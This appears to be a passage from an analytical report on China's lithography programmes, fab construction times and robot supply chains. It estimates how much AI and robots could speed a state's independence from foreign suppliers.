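Reuters' sources said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because the team has struggled to get optics as precise as Zeiss's. This may be because the recruits came from ASML, while the knowledge of how to make the mirrors is at Zeiss, in Germany.

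The light is also too weak. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives figures for two research teams. Lin's team turns 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, where a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. A team in Harbin has reached around 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 in ASML's machines. A sixth of the light means printing at roughly a sixth of the speed, at best. If the mirrors also reflected 65% of the light instead of 70%, as in the earlier example, the share of ASML's light that reached the wafer would be

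(1 ÷ 6) × (0.65 ÷ 0.70)¹⁰ ≈ 8%.

China would need about a dozen such machines to match the output of one of ASML's.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) describes the 2028 goal as the start of mass production, which is a much harder target. ASML took more than a decade to go from its first research installations in 2006 to commercial use. China could therefore print its first EUV chip on schedule and still be many years from producing such chips in volume.

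In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source, which is even further from a finished machine. The company said the light source had 90% domestic components and would be ready for sale in three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that its performance is far below what chipmakers need. Korean specialists told Jo they doubted China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said China had announced a DUV machine with similar excitement a few years earlier. Ahn had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

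### Five immersion machines

That older technology has since made more progress. An immersion DUV machine has a layer of water between its lens and the wafer, which lets it print finer patterns. In a single exposure, the finest line it can print is roughly

0.28 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The narrowest line a lithography machine can print is about 0.28 times the wavelength of its light, divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor of 0.28 is close to the best that fabs achieve in practice. The most advanced DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres. A good dry lens has an aperture of 0.93, which gives lines of about 58 nanometres. Putting water between the lens and the wafer raises the aperture to 1.35 and narrows the lines to about 40 nanometres. EUV machines, with light of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, can reach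 about 11 nanometres.

Fabs can go below 40 nanometres with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, though this slows production and lowers yield. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, does this with ASML's immersion machines to make what the industry calls 7-nanometre chips (the name no longer matches any dimension on the chip). A domestic immersion machine would therefore let China make more AI chips even without EUV.

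In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making DUV lithography machines. A Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in 2023 with 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked start-up whose machine SMIC had been testing since 2025. Aishengna plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

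Five machines are too few to call "mass production." Reuters reported that SMIC and two other chipmakers were expected to receive them later in 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported a day later that Aishengna had already delivered all five. Either way, the machines are for testing. Nobody has published how many wafers they print an hour or how accurately they align one layer with the next. ASML's best immersion machine prints 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers to within 2.5 nanometres.

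| Machine | Chinese maker | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography for chip packaging | AMIES, which split from SMEE in 2025 | Customers buy and use it |
| Dry DUV | SMEE | On sale, but very few buyers |
| Immersion DUV | Aishengna | About five machines, for testing in fabs |
| EUV | State project that Huawei coordinates | One prototype, no chips |

In November 2026 SMEE also said that more than 90% of the key components in its machines for printing chips were domestic and that the machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The claim covers only SMEE's machines, so it is not evidence about Aishengna's. SMEE's most advanced model on sale in August was still a dry machine, according to Tom's Hardware.

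A percentage like this is a poor measure of independence anyway, because the remaining tenth may include the parts that are hardest to make. Most of Aishengna's components are also domestic, but some critical ones come from Japan, and late deliveries of those parts limited output to about five machines this year. Japan could also stop supplying them. Even a fab with an entirely Chinese machine could need foreign supplies to run it, because Chinese firms make less than 1% of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, that the main kinds of DUV machine need.

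### What the forecasters had expected

A month before the July news about Aishengna, the AI Futures Project had forecast that Chinese immersion DUV machines would be in large-scale commercial use for 7-nanometre chips in the mid-2030s. The forecasters already knew that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng machine and that mass production might start as early as 2027. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated the July news as an embarrassment for them, but large-scale commercial use is a harder test than making a few machines.

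The forecasters used two methods to estimate when China would make 7-nanometre chips with its own lithography machines. The first used the history of the whole industry. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018, 30 years after the first experimental DUV machine, and adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Counting from ASML's first DUV product in 1991 makes the interval 27 years, and adding that to SMEE's first DUV product in 2011 gives 2038. The second method compared individual machines. The forecasters judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another 8 years to release a model capable of 7-nanometre production, and TSMC was mass-producing such chips 3 years after that. The same intervals suggest a Chinese date between 2033 and 2036.

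The second method makes it easy to see how much the July news should change the forecast. Suppose Aishengna's 2026 machine is as good as the model ASML released in 2009, the one that press reports most often compare it with. The dates then become

2026 + (2015 − 2009) = 2032 and 2026 + (2018 − 2009) = 2035.

Both are only one year earlier than before, so five machines are very weak evidence against the forecast. Twenty machines in 2027 would be much stronger evidence if chipmakers used them for ordinary production.

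A better reason to think the forecast is too slow is that ASML's pace depended on what its customers wanted as well as on technical difficulty. In 1991 nobody was trying to make 7-nanometre chips, and ASML had little reason to develop machines far beyond chipmakers' needs. A country that knows exactly what it wants to copy should be able to move faster, especially with state funding. The forecasters mention several such advantages, but also note that Chinese suppliers and fabs have less experience than ASML's partners had.

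Analysts at the bank UBS expect high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines much sooner, in two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that they also think Chinese EUV machines are unlikely within a decade. The two DUV forecasts are compatible, since a company could make many machines before its customers mastered 7-nanometre production on them.

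The UBS range may seem slow compared with China's plans, but how many machines would be enough depends on the goal. ASML supplied 131 immersion machines in 2025 (Financial News, 2026), so five machines are about 4% of its output that year. ASML will also be hard to catch. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, while customers keep asking for more. If ASML's immersion output grows by 30% in 2027, it will rise by about 39 machines a year, and Aishengna's will rise by 15.

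China only needs to replace its own imports, not match ASML's worldwide sales. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year. If Aishengna made 20 in 2027 and doubled its output every year, it would pass that rate in 2029. If each machine did only half the work of an imported one, China would need 90 a year, and Aishengna would reach that in 2030. Under these optimistic assumptions, China could replace most of its DUV imports long before it threatened ASML's position elsewhere, though it would still depend on Japanese parts.

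For EUV, the AI Futures Project's methods give dates from 2037 to 2044. The earliest dates depend on the Chinese prototype being comparable to the demonstration machines ASML installed at research partners from 2006. That comparison may overrate the prototype, which has not printed anything yet. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic and predicts "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030, though ASML's own machines could have been called pre-commercial for 13 years.

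Some of the most sceptical forecasts come from Zeiss and ASML, which both have reason to reassure their shareholders. Zeiss, like UBS, puts Chinese EUV 10 to 15 years away, according to DIGITIMES (2026), and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says Chinese lithography makers have made no significant progress. The Korean academics have less at stake, and they also expect EUV to take at least a decade.

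### Why other chipmaking tools came first

Chinese companies have done far better with the machines that work on the wafer before and after printing. Deposition tools add thin films of material, and etching tools cut the printed pattern into them. By 2025 domestic suppliers had more than 40% of the Chinese market for both, compared with 18% for lithography, where they mostly sold older machines and packaging tools. Their share of all chipmaking equipment was 35%, up from about 10% three years earlier. Naura, a Chinese maker of deposition and etching tools, is now the world's fifth-largest chip-equipment company.

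Chipmakers use these tools in volume. The memory maker YMTC got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before American export restrictions hit it in 2022. It is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools. This shift has taken about four years, without anything close to full automation.

Part of the explanation is probably technical. Several companies in the United States and Japan make etching and deposition tools, so the relevant skills are spread more widely and no single buyer has tied up the best suppliers. A fab also needs these tools for many steps, some fairly easy. A newcomer can start with an easy step, earn money and learn from a working fab before trying a harder one. SMEE also found an easy market in packaging, but packaging machines work at a much coarser scale, and its success there has not led to success in printing chips.

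Incentives also differed. YMTC had to replace the American suppliers it lost, whereas most Chinese chipmakers could still buy from ASML. China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese companies were aggressively buying advanced DUV machines, which the rules barred only certain named firms from buying. A fab that could get ASML machines had little reason to help a domestic maker fix its inferior ones.

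ASML's executives make much the same point. In October 2026 Fouquet said that Chinese lithography makers lacked motivation as well as progress, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned the same week that a proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would speed up China's efforts. The law would stop five Chinese chip companies from buying immersion machines and end servicing of the ones they have. Dassen has sales to protect, but his argument is plausible, and the record of etching tools supports it.

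A fully committed country would need less time than China's slow progress with DUV suggests, because China could buy better foreign machines for most of that period. EUV is a stricter test, because no Chinese company has been able to buy an EUV machine since 2019. But China's progress with EUV probably makes replacement look easier than it would be for a leading state without the same help, because the prototype relied heavily on former ASML staff and on parts from ASML, Nikon and Canon.

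### The part AI has played

No public account of the EUV or DUV programme says that AI sped it up. The EUV team finished its prototype in early 2025, before AI agents could do long engineering tasks on their own. The AI Futures Project thinks coding agents could already help, because an EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and that better simulations and automated laboratories might help more later. It calls the size of the effect a large source of uncertainty and does not adjust its dates for it.

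China's record is therefore most useful as a baseline for work that people do with little help from AI. According to the AI Futures Project, ASML took 12 to 14 years to go from a demonstration machine to commercial 5-nanometre production. If China had the same work to do from 2025 and AI made all of it three times as fast, China would finish in 2029 or 2030. A tenfold speed-up would cut the time to little more than a year. Finishing in the six months that Kokotajlo suggested for a superintelligent leader would require a speed-up of 24 to 28 times, even with a demonstration machine already built.

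China's experience doesn't rule out such speeds, but it shows which work would have to get faster. Better software might improve the light source or find the cause of a fault sooner. It would do much less to shorten the wait for parts from Japan, which is Aishengna's most immediate problem.

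## How long a chip fab takes to build and bring into production

A country with all the lithography machines it needs still has to build fabs to put them in. American fabs of the 2010s took an average of two and a half years from the start of construction to production, and TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half. Those builders could buy their machines abroad, and TSMC already knew how to make the chips.

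### From empty land to working chips

Before construction, a chipmaker chooses a site, designs the building and applies for permits. In the United States, the process from design and permits to the first wafers takes 38 months, according to Semiconductor Digest. Construction takes 24 to 30 of those months, based on averages in *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a Center for Security and Emerging Technology study. That leaves roughly 8 to 14 months for the earlier work, although the two sources may use slightly different endpoints.

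The shell and cleanroom take the longest. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists construction of a Texas Instruments building in Sherman, with one cleanroom and a central plant, as running from September 2022 to August 2024, or 23 months. According to 3DTested, builders finish the structure, wiring and plumbing before they fit the ventilation, then check that temperature, pressure and humidity stay steady before the production tools come in.

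The chipmaker can order those tools while the building goes up, often a year or more ahead, so delivery adds no time unless the supplier is late. Delivery is still a big operation, since a single EUV machine fills 40 freight containers.

A large fab has about 2,000 tools, and each needs an average of 50 connections to utilities such as power, gas and water, so installers must make about 100,000 connections. Most tools take hours or days to install and tune, but lithography machines take much longer. Getting the first group of tools to work together takes months. Installers can start in one part of the cleanroom while builders finish another.

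Engineers then qualify the tools, which means running tests to prove that each one does its job. They can test a single tool in days or weeks, but proving the whole line requires a complete pass through it, which takes up to four months. They can qualify the first tools while installing later ones.

Raising the yield can take another year or so, and how much it matters depends on the size of the chip. A simple estimate of the share of chips that work is

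yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Suppose a new fab starts with D = 0.5. A control chip of half a square centimetre then has a yield of 78%, but an AI processor of 8 square centimetres has a yield of under 2%. If engineers reduce D to 0.1, the yields rise to 95% and 45%. (Designers add spare circuits to large chips, so real yields are better than this.) A state could therefore make simple chips for its weapons soon after opening a fab, and still wait many months for useful numbers of AI processors.

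If engineers halved the defects with each four-month pass through the fab, cutting them from 0.5 to 0.1 would take 2.3 passes, or about nine months. They could add more tools in the meantime.

### How countries compare

VerWey compared 635 new fabs built between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 682 days from the start of construction to production. Japan was fastest at 584 days, while South Korea took 620 and the Americas 736. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when China averaged 675 and Taiwan 642. The comparison excludes time spent on design and permits, as well as extensions to existing fabs.

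Semiconductor Digest gives a similar ranking, with 38 months for the United States, 34 for Europe and about 20 for one very large American-owned fab in Taiwan. It also reports that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan. Inexperience is probably one cause of the slow American pace. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* finds that few American builders have the skills for such projects, because the country went more than 20 years without large-scale fab construction.

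By VerWey's averages for the 2010s, an American fab built at Taiwanese speed would open nine months sooner, but construction would still take 21 months.

### Arizona and other American projects

| Project | Construction starts | Tools go in | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | April 2021 | From December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Announced December 2022 | From third quarter of 2026 (plan) | Second half of 2027 (plan) |
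| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | January 2022 (original plan) | From April 2026 | 2027 (plan) |
| TSMC, Brazos County, Texas | 2027 (proposal) | Mostly 2030 | 2031 |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about 20 months to reach tool installation and another 23 to reach volume production. TrendForce reported a one-year delay during that time. By late 2024 the fab's yields were comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix, but the fab was still increasing its output in mid-2026.

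TSMC first planned to open its second Arizona fab in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Commits to $40 Billion Investment of Arizona Fab*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that the date slipped to 2028, then moved forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. The building is already complete. New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years* reports that the company wants to build future Arizona fabs in two years each.

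TSMC's plans for a new site in Texas are much slower. Downing (2026), in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, reports that most of the $14 billion for tools is budgeted for 2030. TSMC is using the filing to ask for a tax break and hasn't committed to the site, so the dates may be cautious. If it built next to its Arizona fabs, it could use existing suppliers and training programmes. WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026) lists both among Arizona's advantages.

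Samsung's fab in Taylor is the clearest case of delay. In 2021, the company planned to start building in January 2022 and receive a tax break from 2024, according to Community Impact (2021). It did not hold a ceremony for the first tools until April 2026. According to yam News's *德州成晶片新重鎮 台積電馬斯克比鄰* (2026), Samsung aims for trial production by the end of 2026 and full production in 2027, about five years after construction was due to start. TrendForce blamed an earlier part of the delay on missing government subsidies. A lack of money or demand can therefore add years to a project regardless of how fast the fab can be built, and a determined government could avoid most of that delay.

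TSMC took 43 months to build and tune its Arizona fab, under better conditions than a state would have if it were rebuilding the industry without such a firm. TSMC was copying a process it already ran in Taiwan, with its own experienced staff and the same foreign tools. When a chip failed, its engineers could compare the Arizona line with one that worked. A state that had lost access to TSMC would also have to develop the process, and if it had lost ASML and the Japanese toolmakers too, it would be testing that new process on new machines.

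### Why suppliers wait

A fab also needs a steady supply of very pure chemicals, gases and spare parts. McKinsey estimates that materials make up 25% of the lifetime cost of making chips, compared with about 35% for equipment. American officials had hoped suppliers would follow the big fabs to the United States. But Taiwanese suppliers told Dan Kim, then chief economist of the office that handed out American chip subsidies, to "come back when there is a third fab". Kim recalls this in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*.

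A chemical plant costs nearly as much to run for one customer as for three. Suppose a plant costs $150 million a year to run and each fab buys $60 million of its product a year (these numbers are invented). With one fab nearby, the supplier loses $90 million a year. With two it loses $30 million, and with three it makes $30 million. Until the third fab opens, the supplier does better to ship from Taiwan.

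Subsidies made little difference, because materials projects did not qualify for the tax credit that fabs received. Kim says his office would have had to pay about 40% of a materials project's cost, compared with the 5 to 15% it added to the tax credit for fabs, and it had only $39 billion for the whole industry. When security officials asked whether that sum could end America's dependence on China and Taiwan, Kim said it could not and that even $3 trillion would only "maybe" be enough.

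TSMC has broken ground on its fifth Arizona fab, so suppliers have less reason to wait before building plants there. A government that feared a cut-off in supply could also cover the losses of a supplier's plant that had only one customer. It would need to do so early, because the plant takes time to build, the fab has to test the plant's products before relying on them, and many of the materials expire too soon to stockpile for long.

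### The memory shortage of 2026

In the ChinaTalk interview, Kim also predicted that memory chips would run short in 2026, because data centres were buying ordinary memory as well as the specialised kind, and that prices would "skyrocket". Kim's current employer, the research firm TechInsights, thought the chip industry's revenue would reach $1 trillion that year, three years earlier than expected, largely because of the shortage.

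A new fab can't reach production quickly, even when prices are very high. A company that started building one on 1 January 2026 would reach production in November 2027 at VerWey's worldwide average pace, and in July 2028 at the American pace of the 2010s.

Memory makers may also have been slow to start building. When planning the subsidies, Kim worried that fabs begun during a boom would open during a glut. A government could remove that worry by promising to buy the output, so the shortage is a poor guide to how quickly a state could decide to build.

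### What exists of Terafab

Elon Musk's Terafab is the most ambitious attempt to build an American fab without a company like TSMC in charge. SpaceX's *Project Description*, part of an application for a Texas tax break, proposes up to four phases costing $55 billion to $119 billion. One of the project's aims is to reduce reliance on foreign supply chains.

SpaceX's Terafab project has foundations and permits but has not yet produced chips. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026) described photographs from September of poured concrete and newly cleared land at a site in Texas. *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reported in early December that the $16.8 billion first phase was starting there. Musk expects to start commissioning tools at the project's smaller research site in Austin in the first half of 2027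 (东方财富网, *马斯克：Terafab自研芯片工厂项目进展迅速*, 2026).

Musk hopes for a first test chip from Austin in May or June 2027 and volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called these dates "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on them (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*). If the 2028 target refers to the Grimes County plant, it allows 19 to 24 months from groundbreaking, about the same as the fast build in Taiwan. At the average American build time for the 2010s, the plant would open in mid-2029. The Texas Comptroller lists construction of the second phase for 2029 to 2031 and of the fourth for 2035 to 2036.

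Terafab would still depend on foreign suppliers even if it met these dates. The application relies on partnerships with established chipmakers and toolmakers, Intel has joined the project, and Musk has thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries. TSMC has discussed using part of the site, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that if it does, "the fab has to be run by TSMC" (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*). Musk says his own companies will run the fab. If they reach good yields by the end of 2028, that would be strong evidence that a newcomer with money, Intel's help and imported tools can learn to make advanced chips quickly.

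### What AI and robot crews could shorten

Robots could help most with construction and installation. TSMC expects to need about 18,000 construction workers in Texas at the peak in 2029, and such workers are scarce. If a human crew works 50 hours a week and robots work at the same pace for 150, the robots would do three times as much in a week. If a quarter of the time for these two steps is spent on things no crew can hurry, such as waiting for concrete to cure, robots would cut the total time by half.

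AI could help more with the later steps. Assume that qualification takes one four-month pass through the fab and two months of analysis, that AI cuts the analysis time to almost nothing, and that each pass removes three-quarters of the remaining defects when AI chooses the changes, compared with half when human engineers do. The table applies these assumptions to the 43 months that TSMC's first Arizona fab took. The split of the last 23 months among the three later steps is invented.

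| Step | Months in Arizona | Months with AI and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Shell and cleanroom | 20 | 10 |
| Installing tools | 8 | 4 |
| Qualification | 6 | 4 |
| Raising yield | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 23 |

If human crews already worked two shifts, or 100 hours a week, the total with robots would be 30 months. Even with infinitely fast robots, it would be 16 months. Getting much below that requires moving wafers through the fab faster. Test wafers might take two months instead of four if they never had to wait for a tool. That would cut the total with infinitely fast robots to about 11 months.

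Arizona is a slow baseline, however. Taiwanese builders have put up a large fab in about 20 months with human crews, so a leading state that combined their methods with robots might take considerably less than 23 months.

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, built in 168 days, shows that a large factory can go up quickly. But even if TSMC had built its Arizona shell and cleanroom in 168 days, the first fab would still have taken about 29 months instead of 43, because most of the remaining time went on installing tools and making chips. A car plant needs far fewer connections per machine, and its air doesn't have to be cleaner than a hospital's. Its workers can also spot a badly fitted door within hours and fix it, whereas a chipmaker may not discover a fault until months after it occurred and usually has to throw the chip away. Both Tesla in Shanghai and TSMC in Arizona were making products they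 already made elsewhere.

If a state also has to develop its own lithography machine, the speed of construction may hardly matter, because builders can finish the shell while engineers are still working on the machine. The later steps have to wait for the machine. On the assumptions in the table, they would take 13 months after the first machines arrived, compared with 23 at Arizona's pace. They would probably take longer with an unproven machine, because engineers would not know whether the machine or the process had caused a chip to fail.

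## Robots, machine tools and their foreign parts

Robot crews might halve the time it takes to build a fab, but they would need gears, motors, batteries and chips, many of which the United States imports. Making these parts at home takes precision machine tools, and most of the best ones come from Japan and Germany. A state that leads in AI could therefore still depend on foreign suppliers for the machines it wants its AI to direct.

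### What robots do now

Factories around the world installed about 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a summary of the yearly count by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). China installed 354,000 of them, the United States almost 38,500, Japan 36,219, South Korea 30,000 and Germany just under 25,000. The IFR expects annual installations worldwide to reach 806,000 in 2029, growth of less than 8% a year.

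The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from almost nothing. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. By the end of September its count for the year had passed 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the first-half total at more than 97%, which leaves fewer than 700 robots made by companies elsewhere. 廖 (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the head of a Chinese industry body gave a much higher count of 40,000 for China alone. The two counts may use different definitions of a humanoid, but China's share is similar in both.

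Few of these robots work in industry. Counterpoint found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, while 13% went to factories and 5% to warehouses. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in half a year. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) reports that UBTech, one of the largest makers, puts its Walker S2 at 30 to 50% of human productivity, and only in tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control. If all 4,000 matched that and worked three times as many hours as a person, they would replace 3,600 to 6,000 workers. By comparison, the site TSMC has proposed in Brazos County, Texas, would need about 18,000 construction workers at its peak, and building work is much harder than stacking boxes.

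Fastening parts together is still difficult for humanoid robots. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* lists a trial in which two Xiaomi humanoids fitted nuts on a car assembly line for three hours. Each cycle took 76 seconds, and 90.2% succeeded. There were therefore about 14 failures in 140 attempts, or one every 13 minutes, so somebody had to stay nearby. One reason for the difficulty, according to an engineering dean quoted in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), is that the threads have to line up and some nuts are slightly the wrong size, so an experienced mechanic adjusts the angle by feel. The same article describes a robot for clothing factories that works at 20 to 30% of human speed and needs a different hand for each step. Companies often turned down the reporter's requests to see humanoids at work, usually because the robots were back in the laboratory for adjustment.

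Companies are ordering humanoid robots anyway. BYD, the Chinese carmaker, plans to put more than 20,000 of its own humanoids into its factories in 2026. UBTech's chief brand officer says manufacturers are afraid of falling behind competitors, and Fortune (2026) reports that many of China's orders in 2025 came from state-owned companies. Shipments are therefore a poor measure of how useful the robots are.

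Factories can be highly automated without humanoids. Since 2001, the Japanese robot maker Fanuc has had a plant where robots help make other robots, and it can run up to 30 days with nobody inside. This works because parts arrive in known positions and people have planned the movements in advance. People still program the machines, replace worn cutting tools and repair breakdowns. They also have to plan the work again for each new product, which is a serious limitation for a state trying to make something for the first time.

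Newer robot factories also need many workers. Agility Robotics, an American company, plans to employ 500 people at a factory meant to produce 10,000 humanoids a year. Epoch AI estimates its present output at 150 to 500.

### How fast output could grow

Epoch estimated how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and money were no obstacle. It assumed that human engineers and workers would still run everything, and it left out any help from robots in building more robots.

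Epoch's first method applies the speed-up it found in wartime production, a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, to robots. Production of wheeled robots, for example, now grows 1.22 times a year, doubling every 42 months. If a surge in demand multiplied that growth factor by 1.4, the low end of the range, production would grow 1.7 times a year and double in under 16 months. For mature types of robot, Epoch estimates doubling times of 10 to 16 months. For humanoids, the method gives production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

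The other method starts from parts. Epoch divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number that a humanoid needs. The scarcest are reducers, compact gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so there are enough for

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids.

| Part | Humanoids a year that present world output could supply |
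|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution position sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

These figures hold only if every part goes to humanoid robots. Robot production could rise a hundredfold without exhausting the supply of cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring.

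Epoch thinks strong demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Its final estimate for the end of 2030 is a little lower, with 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. In *AI 2027*, factories make a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, two years earlier. Epoch's estimate doesn't refute that scenario, because superintelligence runs the factories in it, but it does show how much the AI would have to speed up production.

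The number of reducers per robot is uncertain. Epoch's typical humanoid has fairly simple hands, whereas Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. If other makers copied Tesla, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers.

Epoch counts the whole world's parts, which is the bigger problem for a leader that fears a cut-off. If the leader made 5% of the world's reducers (an invented share), it could build only 25,000 humanoids a year after a cut-off. Reaching 5 million a year would take 7.6 doublings, or between six and ten years at 10 to 16 months per doubling. If AI and robots could double reducer output every five months, it would take just over three years.

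### Where the parts come from

China makes more than three-quarters of the world's batteries and about nine-tenths of the strong magnets used in electric motors. Refiners outside China produce enough of the main magnet metals for 8.7 million robots a year, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, though other industries want those metals too. China and Japan are both large producers of servo motors. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* points out that many of a humanoid's most important parts resemble those in electric cars, so China's car industry has given its robot makers a head start.

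Japan's strength is in gears. One Japanese company, Nabtesco, says it makes about 60% of the precision reducers in the joints of medium and large industrial robots, and another, Harmonic Drive Systems, is a leading maker of strain wave reducers. Chinese competitors are catching up. Epoch attributes this to their lower profit margins and to the fact that Chinese suppliers, robot makers and customers often share an industrial district, which lets them try out changes quickly.

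Production of other parts is more spread out. Large bearing makers operate in Sweden, Germany, Japan and the United States. Japan's Sony sells about half of the world's image sensors by value. American companies design many of the chips that control robots, but foreign factories make most of the advanced ones. China, in turn, depends on some American parts. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that UBTech puts Texas Instruments components in its robots and that Texas Instruments has bought UBTech humanoids for its chip plants.

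Apart from the advanced chips, these parts are all easier to copy than an EUV mirror. Makers of reducers work to tolerances of micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) rather than nanometres, and they don't need a cleanroom. American companies already know how to make batteries, magnets, motors and precision gears. They would mostly have to make far more of them, though more gears would also require more machines to cut and grind them. Binder's growth model is much better suited to expanding production than to building a first EUV machine.

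### Machines that make machines

Machine tools, such as lathes, milling machines and gear grinders, shape metal, usually by cutting or grinding it. China produces roughly a third of the world's machine tools by value, Germany and Japan together about a quarter, and the United States less than a tenth. China is weaker in the most accurate machines and buys many of them from Japan, Germany and Switzerland. Many machine tools also contain an imported computer that steers the cutting. The leading suppliers of these computers are Fanuc and the German company Siemens.

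Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of full automation, but notes that the machine tools needed to build them are in short supply. A country without enough machine tools faces a circular problem, because it needs gear grinders to stop importing gears, and it needs the machine tools that make grinders to stop importing grinders.

A country can get out of the loop by making machines more accurate than those it starts with, though this can be slow. In the nineteenth century, the English engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted a method for making a very flat metal plate without a flatter one to copy. A worker rubs three plates together in pairs and scrapes off the high spots. Two plates can fit each other perfectly if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three plates can all fit one another only if all of them are flat. Such work takes careful measurement and skilled hands,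 and makers of some of the best machine tools still have workers scrape the sliding surfaces by hand. AI-controlled robots would have to acquire this tacit knowledge too.

A hypothetical example with invented numbers illustrates how much the loop could delay a leader. The leader has 100 gear grinders, enough to supply 500,000 humanoids a year, and wants to supply 10 million, so it needs 1,900 more grinders. A foreign company that sold it 500 a year would deliver them in just under four years. If the company refused, and the leader's own factory made 20 in the first year and doubled its output every year after that, the leader would have all 1,900 after six and a half years.

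Stockpiling 1,000 grinders before the cut-off would save only about a year, because the factory would still make very few grinders in its first years. Importing machine tools for the grinder factory would help more. If they let it start at 160 grinders a year instead of 20, it would finish in 3.6 years, slightly sooner than the foreign supplier. A leader planning for independence should therefore start by importing the machines it needs to make other machines.

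### The United States and China

China installs nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States and has about 2 million in use, 4.5 times as many as Japan, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). American factories buy most of their industrial robots from Japanese and European companies, while Chinese companies supplied 55% of the robots installed in China's factories in 2025, or 195,000.

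That share had been 57% a year earlier. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that installations by foreign suppliers rose 27% in 2025, compared with 15% for domestic ones. Ten years after the start of a national robot strategy, Chinese factories still installed about 159,000 foreign-brand robots in a year. A cut-off would hurt less than if all of these robots were imported, because several foreign companies build robots in China.

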